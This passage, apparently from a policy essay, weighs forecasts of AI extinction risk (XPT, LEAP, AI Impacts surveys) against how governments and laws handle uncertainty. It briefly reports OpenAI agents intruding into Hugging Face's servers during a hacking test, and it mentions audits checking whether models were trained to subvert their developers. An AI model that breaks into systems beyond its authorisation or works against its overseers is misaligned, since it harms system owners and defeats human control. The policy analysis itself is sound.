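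The superforecasters did better on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the climate experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters predicted less change than the specialists in both fields, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate. This may reflect a general tendency to expect little change rather than a problem specific to AI.

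Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to rule out chance. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, whose scores would have put them around the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suit such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

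Neither rule helps forecast extinction. The first predicts that humanity will survive because it has survived so far, and the second has no trend to extend.

The tournament found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk, and this supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case more than any of its other results. A minister choosing between 0.38% and 3% can't rely on the group with the better record, because the two groups' records are about the same, or on the best individual forecasters, because they disagree with one another.

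However, a test with 38 questions can easily miss a real correlation, because luck affects scores and weakens the measured correlation between skill and opinion. Suppose only a fifth of the variation in scores came from lasting differences in skill. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs about risk would then appear as about 0.13, which a study of 169 people would often fail to distinguish from zero. The institute has therefore found no evidence that better forecasters give higher or lower risk estimates, but it would need many more questions to rule out a difference.

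The forecasters can point out that the XPT's predictions were specific enough to turn out wrong, and that both groups underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters' 0.38%, which some people quote as the sober estimate, came from the same group that gave Olympiad gold by 2025 a 2.3% chance. Faster progress on mathematics doesn't show that AI will kill anyone, but the superforecasters themselves estimated that the arrival of AGI by 2070 would make extinction this century more than four times as likely. If they underestimated how soon AGI will come, they probably also underestimated the risk by their own standards.

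More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%. Relying on Bostrom's judgment avoids a dispute over how to define AGI, though he could be undecided too.

### Forecasts since the tournament

In June 2025, the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of experts and superforecasters that it surveys. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the panel's superforecasters earned that title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. They have sustained that accuracy for several years, mainly on world politics.

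*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes the panel's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median date for a demanding form of AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. In the XPT, superforecasters had been more doubtful than experts about fast progress. The three-year difference is small, and both the participants and the question had changed since the XPT, but superforecasters are no longer obviously more cautious than experts, at least about dates.

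Experts on the panel still expect much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial press. In 71% of the panel's forecasts, the public predicted even slower progress than the experts. For example, experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10%.

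People who expect AGI soon have also begun to check their own forecasts against results. At the start of 2025 the AI Digest, a website about AI trends, asked its readers to predict the year's progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, written with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, describes the survey as a way to track something like the worldview of *AI 2027*. Members of the AI Futures Project also recorded their own forecasts in advance. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the respondents' combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

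These forecasters predicted benchmark results much better than the XPT's did, though one year ahead is easier to forecast than three. Their revenue error is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the economy will absorb AI slowly, because even these enthusiasts underestimated how much customers would pay for it. However, higher revenue doesn't show that productivity has risen, because a firm can pay for software long before it reorganises its work.

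The same forecasters' median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. Being right about benchmarks in 2025 does not imply being right about 2030, and the AI Futures Project itself describes that kind of inference as naive. Forecasters can extend a trend accurately for a year without knowing whether it will change later or whether it leads to the outcome they are trying to predict. The project's dated predictions about AI doing research would be a stronger test, since its wider forecast depends on them. The project has already moved its dates for strong AGI later once, during 2025.

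### Who answers a survey

The most widely quoted figures for the risk from AI come from the research group AI Impacts. Katja Grace, who has led its survey of AI researchers four times, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the survey's methods are more robust than people think. The group published its latest results in September 2026, during the alarm over Anthropic's warnings, but it had collected the answers in December 2024, so they show what researchers thought before the incidents of 2026.

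Portfolio reports that the median researcher gave a 10% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and that the mean was 18.3%. Aaron Scher summarizes the median view as a 10% chance that AI kills us all, but the question also covered losses of power in which nobody dies. That broader question could explain some of the difference from the XPT, whose experts were estimating deaths.

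The median rose from 5% to 10% in a year, but opinion may have changed much less than that suggests. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from one round number to the next when only a few answers change. Among the 1,489 people who answered any of three versions of the question, 51% said 10% or more. If 2% of the 1,489 had said 5% instead, the group's median would have been below 10%.

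The researchers did not agree on an estimate around 10%, since a quarter of them gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything. He argues that a non-expert can usually trust an expert consensus, but that there isn't one here.

Non-response makes the result harder to interpret. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and after removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers who worry about AI might be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about it. If those who would say 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, their 51% share of respondents would correspond to about 34% of all the researchers invited. For their share of those invited to be only 10%, they would have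 to have been more than nine times as likely to reply.

Non-response could easily make a majority opinion look like a minority one, but it probably couldn't make a common opinion look rare. Comparing response rates between groups such as professors and students can't rule out the problem, because it doesn't show how worried the non-respondents are. The survey probably also reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Some of those people joined because they think AI is safe, and others because they think it isn't, so it is hard to guess which way this shifts the median.

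Critics object to the question as well as the sample. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, written about the previous round, reports complaints that asking people for a probability of extinction encourages the idea that AI poses such a threat. An open question gave a different impression in another study, where only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio.

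Both results could be correct, because someone can see a real chance of catastrophe and worry more about deepfakes this year. But it would be odd to believe literally in a 10% chance of losing everything and still give something else priority, unless the danger seemed far off or impossible to influence. Similarly, in the AI Impacts survey, 83% of researchers were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information in the next thirty years, but only 46% were that concerned about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Perhaps most of them expect the worst dangers after thirty years. Or perhaps many wrote "10%" to mean "it could happen", in which case Narayanan and Kapoor's description of such numbers as feelings is roughly right.

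Researchers who see a risk disagree about whether to slow down. Asked what pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster than now, 34% slower and 29% the current pace. They agreed much more about AI safety research, which 72% wanted to increase.

A second large survey of experts used a much broader definition of "catastrophic" than the XPT. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks each more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years under business as usual. The survey counted a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, which is less than the cost of Hurricane Katrina, as catastrophic. AI experts in the XPT gave a 0.35% chance of catastrophe by 2030, but the XPT's definition required about 800 million deaths.

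### What the wording does

AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would surpass people, using two definitions. *High-level machine intelligence* means AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labor* means that for any occupation, somebody could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers' median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2042, down from 2061 in the 2016 survey. Their median date for an even chance of full automation of labor was 2098.

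An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. The date forecast for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet it is 56 years later. AI Impacts doesn't fully know why. Perhaps people think of abstract exercises when they read "task", and of a nurse or a judge when they read "occupation". A newspaper can make researchers seem to expect such machines much sooner or later by choosing which date to print.

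Even for one definition, a survey can ask when the probability will reach a given level, such as 50%, or what the probability is by a given year, such as 2040. AI Impacts uses both forms. Someone with a settled view would give consistent answers to both, but most people have to make up an answer on the spot, and a year in the question may influence it.

In its first report, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the average expert on its panel saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would write prize-worthy novels and compress years of research into days. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the institute had instead asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled that scenario.

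The share of a panel expected to choose "rapid" isn't the probability of rapid progress. One forecaster might think there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will. Another might be certain that progress will be middling and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid anyway. Both would answer 23%, though the second thinks there is no chance that a majority will choose "rapid". According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute accepted this criticism, to which the blogger titotal contributed, and restored the original wording in its report.

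The largest effect of wording came from the survey in which the public's median estimate for extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. The institute had changed the format and added the examples of rare events at the same time, so their separate effects are unknown. Commenters on the XPT announcement disagreed about the cause. One thought the format mattered because people see percentages in elections and odds in lotteries. To him, 0.1% feels like a low estimate and one in a thousand like a high one, although the two are equal. Another suspected the examples were responsible, and proposed asking one group for percentages after showing them rare events such as death by lightning, and another for odds after common ones such as a coin landing tails.

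Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, accepts that nobody yet knows how to get reliable answers about very small probabilities, so the XPT's estimates could be too high or too low. His colleague who expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants reasoned that most of the experts had already formed a view and that superforecasters are used to both formats. That is plausible, but if the wording changed the AI experts' estimates by a factor of only 600, instead of the 600,000 seen with the public, their 3% would become 1 in 20,000.

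## What governments should do with uncertain forecasts

Governments have to decide whether to license AI models, pay for defences or leave companies alone, even though forecasters' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of thousands. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should make these decisions without using the estimates. Their reasons include what the state owes people whose freedom it limits and what happens when officials multiply a doubtful probability by an enormous loss.

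### Reasons people could accept

The first reason comes from liberal political philosophy, especially John Rawls, who argued that a state should justify its use of power in terms that citizens with different values could reasonably accept. A speed limit meets this standard because a driver who resents it can look up how speed affects deaths. A licensing requirement for AI models wouldn't meet it if the government's only justification was a panel's 3% risk estimate and nobody on the panel could explain why the risk wasn't 0.03%.

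Such a licence would also burden particular people. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example of limits on open models, which anyone can download and modify. The government would have to persuade the start-ups and researchers who depend on these models that a speculative danger justified their sacrifice. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor add that nobody knows how to count the wrong done by an unjustified restriction in a cost-benefit analysis. They saw this objection in practice when California debated an AI safety bill in 2024. Some opponents were companies protecting their own interests, but many of the scholars who joined them thought the government was exceeding its authority based on premises it hadn't defended.

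This is a strong argument against relying on an unexplained number, but a weaker one against restrictions. An official can justify limits on AI agents by describing how OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers, without mentioning extinction. Rawls also applied his standard mainly to constitutional questions and matters of basic justice, and the freedom to release a particular model may not fall into either category.

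People who have to live with a risk can ask for reasons too. Dario Amodei has said there is a one-in-four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Someone with no say in what his company builds could reasonably reject its decision to carry on. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, but that doesn't answer this person's demand that the company justify its decision.

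### Pascal's wager

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God, because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss from believing. Narayanan and Kapoor think similar reasoning strongly influences the AI safety community. If extinction counts as the loss of everybody who might ever live, the loss is so large that its probability hardly matters. If 10^16 people could live in the future, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion would be worth as much as saving ten million lives, and hardly any other public spending could do as much good.

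If any probability of extinction above zero is enough to justify a policy, the policy doesn't depend on evidence, and the opposite policy can easily be justified too. Someone could claim a one-in-a-billion chance that slowing AI down would cause extinction, perhaps by leaving humanity without the tools to stop a plague. By the same reasoning, governments should then speed AI up.

Readers of AI as Normal Technology pointed out that the comparison to Pascal's wager doesn't fit everyone Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the risk is very high, so his case doesn't rest on multiplying a tiny probability by a vast loss. Nick Bostrom wrote a paper about what is wrong with that kind of reasoning. Another reader noted that "extremely unlikely" can mean anything from 2% to 0.0001%, and that the comparison fits only the lower figure. People routinely insure their houses against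 fire, even though the chance of one is below 2%.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that an ungrounded 1% estimate could do a great deal of damage. Even if only people alive today count, a 1% risk to billions of lives could seem to justify stopping AI development. This concern applies to some policies, but others would be worth adopting whether the risk were 1% or 0.1%.

### A break-even calculation

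Suppose a safety measure costs $100 billion and removes a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI. If we value each of the world's 8 billion lives at $1 million, and ignore future generations to avoid Pascal's problem, extinction would be a loss of $8,000 trillion. If the probability of extinction is *p*, the measure prevents an expected loss of *p* × 0.1 × $8,000 trillion, or *p* × $800 trillion. That exceeds the $100 billion cost when *p* is greater than 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125%.

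These inputs are illustrative. American regulators, for example, value a life at more than $10 million when they assess safety rules, and using that figure would lower the threshold to below 1 in 80,000.

In the XPT, the superforecasters' median was 0.38% and the AI experts' was 3%. These estimates differ by a factor of eight, but both are far above 1 in 8,000, so anyone who accepted the other inputs would buy the measure on either one. As with the town's flood barrier, imprecision matters only when the threshold falls inside the plausible range, which it does for some people. One reader of *AI as Normal Technology* listed five steps to an AI takeover whose probabilities multiply to about 1%, but then favoured a figure nearer 1 in 10,000, partly because fear of AI resembled the thinking of doomsday cults. The threshold lies between those two figures, so for that reader a $100 billion decision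 would depend on how much weight the resemblance deserves.

The threshold also depends on how much the measure costs and how well it works:

| Share of the risk removed | Break-even risk for a $100 billion measure | Break-even risk for a $10 trillion measure |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 0.0125% | 1.25% |
| A hundredth | 0.125% | 12.5% |
| A thousandth | 1.25% | never worth buying |

If the $100 billion measure removes only a thousandth of the risk, it is worth the money by the experts' estimate but not by the superforecasters'. The same is true of a $10 trillion measure that removes a tenth of the risk. A long halt to AI development might cost that much.

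Nobody knows whether a given law would remove a tenth of the risk or a thousandth, and that share may be even harder to estimate than the risk itself. A law could also make extinction more likely, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to do. In that case, no value of *p* can justify the law, and a higher *p* means it does more harm.

### The forecast in the critics' advice

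They expect this because, if only a few companies are allowed to build advanced models, many products will depend on the same one, and a single flaw will expose them all. Worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s for this reason. Fewer researchers could study the best models closely. Software developers might lose a tool for finding flaws in their own programs, while determined attackers trained one for themselves.

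These reasons are sensible, but the conclusion that restrictions would raise the risk of extinction is still a forecast with no reference class or track record behind it. If the uncertainty is as deep as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, neither they nor their opponents can be confident about whether restrictions would raise or lower the risk. One reader, however, complained that people who call for restrictions rarely count what society would lose by delaying AI.

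A government's decision on a measure like this implies a probability, even if its ministers never state or think of one. A government that accepts every other input in the example but rejects the measure is acting as if the risk were below 1 in 8,000. Its ministers should be able to say which input they dispute. They might doubt that the measure would work rather than doubt the danger, and that objection requires different evidence.

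Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to act, starting with research. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" in the same sense, because the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They would fund that research, along with studies of how criminals actually use AI, and have companies report failures. This is good advice if the research settles the question in time. The astronomers had seven years and knew that more observations would narrow down the orbit, but AI researchers can't be sure how long they have or whether more research will give them an answer.

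### How much warning each approach needs

Under the *precautionary principle*, governments should act against a potentially catastrophic harm before scientists are certain about it. Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, describes a version that would restrict the most advanced models until developers can adequately prove that they are safe. A government that follows this principle does not have to wait for a warning, which is a great advantage if humanity could not recover from the first disaster. But no developer can prove that a model is free of dangers nobody has thought of. Precaution can also support opposite policies, since a government afraid of a rival country's AI might build its own faster.

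An *if-then commitment* is a promise made in advance to take a particular step if a model has a particular capability. A company might promise that if tests show a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, it will not release the model until it can block such requests. Making this promise doesn't require an estimate of the chance of extinction. But it only works if the tests reveal the capability before it does any harm and the company has enough time to add the safeguards. The intrusion at Hugging Face happened during a test of hacking capability, so in that case the test itself caused the harm. Whoever sets the threshold also has to judge how dangerous a capability is, which brings back some of the uncertainty about probabilities.

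In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but build the institutions and legal powers they may need later. Governments would protect whistleblowers, require companies to share information, and learn to test models themselves. They would also write legal definitions that officials can update without a new statute. Winter and Bullock assume that governments will get some warning, but not enough to build a competent agency in time, so a government that starts hiring testers during a crisis will probably be too late.

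Winter and Bullock say their proposals would impose only negligible burdens on companies, so most of the cost would fall on taxpayers. But they also argue that if transformative AI may be coming soon, "virtually anything" that slightly improves the odds of a good outcome is worth its cost. That claim could justify almost any amount of spending, and it isn't true if "may" means one in a million. They therefore rely on a rough probability too, though a much less demanding one than a percentage for extinction, because it only has to be high enough to justify some inspectors and a secure reporting system.

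*Resilience* means limiting damage and speeding up recovery, whatever the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate it with phishing, in which criminals use emails to trick people into giving away passwords. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, so training models to refuse won't stop much phishing. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Similarly, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, regardless of how the customer learned what to order.

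Kapoor and Narayanan defended this approach in May 2026, in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view that AI will affect jobs slowly but thinks its dangers call for "extraordinary" rules on what companies may sell. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on harms that haven't happened, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for them, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. They think such interventions can be justified, but that the more extraordinary one is, the better its justification must be.

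Some critics think keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands would be harder than controlling nuclear weapons. A bomb requires enriched uranium, which is difficult to get, and governments have still needed decades of inspections and diplomacy, and sometimes military force. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. By these critics' estimate, publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To preserve even that gap, a government would have to control access to capable models and restrict open ones, and tighten those restrictions as models became cheaper to build. The critics note that American officials once tried to restrict encryption software, which later made online banking possible.

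Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent for resilience is software that searches automatically for security flaws. It has been far better than people at this for years, and anyone can download it. Defenders gained more from it than attackers did, partly because they know their own systems better. The spread of internet attacks was still painful at first, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be in real danger from AI-assisted attacks unless governments invest in protecting them.

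Resilience measures, such as backups that let a hospital restore its records, can work with little warning of any particular attack. But they depend on society surviving the first attack, so they cannot help after extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better defences would also obstruct a misaligned AI, because it would have to break into the same systems as a criminal. The AI Futures Project doubts that such defences would stop a much more capable system.

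Resilience also depends on competent government. Kapoor and Narayanan write that the American federal government isn't known for the funding, coordination and rapid communication that resilience requires, and they suspect this is why restrictions on a few companies look tempting. An official might reasonably prefer a crude rule she can enforce to an excellent programme that the government won't carry out. Kapoor and Narayanan respond that governments will need these skills for every later technology too.

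In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that some resilience policies are a gamble. Early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers would help in any future, and Winter and Bullock want much the same measures. Encouraging open models would help if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend encouraging open models cautiously and being ready to change course. This advice only makes sense if superintelligence is fairly unlikely to arrive soon, so they too are relying on a judgement about probability. A government's ability to change course would also be limited, because nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

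### What laws and companies relied on

The main laws and company policies of 2025 and 2026 don't use a probability of extinction to decide who must do what. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but sets no numerical limit on that probability. It presumes a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can also designate models on other grounds, including their capabilities and number of users. For many other systems, the Act's requirements depend on how people use them, and hiring software, for example, is generally "high-risk". Narayanan and Kapoor object to labelling whole fields this way, because an insurer might use AI to decide claims or merely to read scanned forms. The Act partly meets this objection by exempting some systems that perform only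 narrow procedural tasks.

Illinois passed a law in 2026 that covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), California and New York have similar laws with virtually the same definition of "catastrophic risk". The Illinois General Assembly's published text defines it as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Those thresholds are far below human extinction, so a legislator can support the law without any opinion on extinction. Its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, defended it by comparing AI to cars, electricity and air travel, according to the Daily Herald.

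Computing power and revenue are easy to check, but neither measures danger. The revenue threshold mainly separates companies that can afford the paperwork from those that can't. The computing threshold will cover more models as developers spend more. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that the number of models above it will rise from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The computing threshold could also miss dangerous models as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, in two years a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model with about a ninth of the computing, well below the threshold.

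The Illinois law also contains something like an if-then commitment. From 2028, large developers will have to publish a framework that includes their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An independent auditor will check each year that they comply with the law. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says this requirement goes significantly further than the other two states' laws. Letting developers set their own thresholds suits a technology that changes quickly, but a company that chooses a high threshold will find it easier to comply.

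Many leading companies already had such frameworks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and tie safeguards to the results. OpenAI's limits on Astra's hacking abilities followed from a threshold in its framework. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence led by Yoshua Bengio, doesn't settle on a probability of extinction either. It describes how experts disagree about loss of control over AI and the dilemma this creates for governments. They may adopt useless rules if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait.

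The federal government has mostly relied on promises. In September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary commitments on controls and audits. According to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026), the companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and want an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration's new Super Intelligence Force has also told AI companies to report incidents.

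OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, TheZvi welcomed the agreements but complained that they fell short of Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. One of the assessors, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to examine claims, including the claim that training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. Apollo will publish its methods and conclusions, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence. An assessment like this comes closer than a p(doom) to the explanation that Narayanan and Kapoor think governments owe the public, because other experts can examine the reasoning.

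Probabilities of doom have still played a part in politics. AP mentions Amodei's one-in-four estimate while explaining why advocates want Congress to intervene. Legislators can infer from such a mention that an informed person is worried, but it doesn't help them choose between an audit and a ban.

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three serious bills to consider by December 2026. All three would create a Commerce Department regulator to oversee tests of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

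These bills have a mixed result on Kapoor and Narayanan's three criteria. Blocking a model because of a test result is precautionary, and it may burden a company for what criminals would have done with the model. But a company is more directly responsible for what its own agents do, and the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that harm others. An act of Congress would also go through the normal process. Hashim and his colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, so the same restriction would be less extraordinary as a law than it is now.

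Passing any of them will be difficult. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes interest in both parties but cautions that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the act became law in the middle of 2027, those measures would start at the end of 2028, nine months after the date by which OpenAI hopes to have built a fully autonomous AI researcher.
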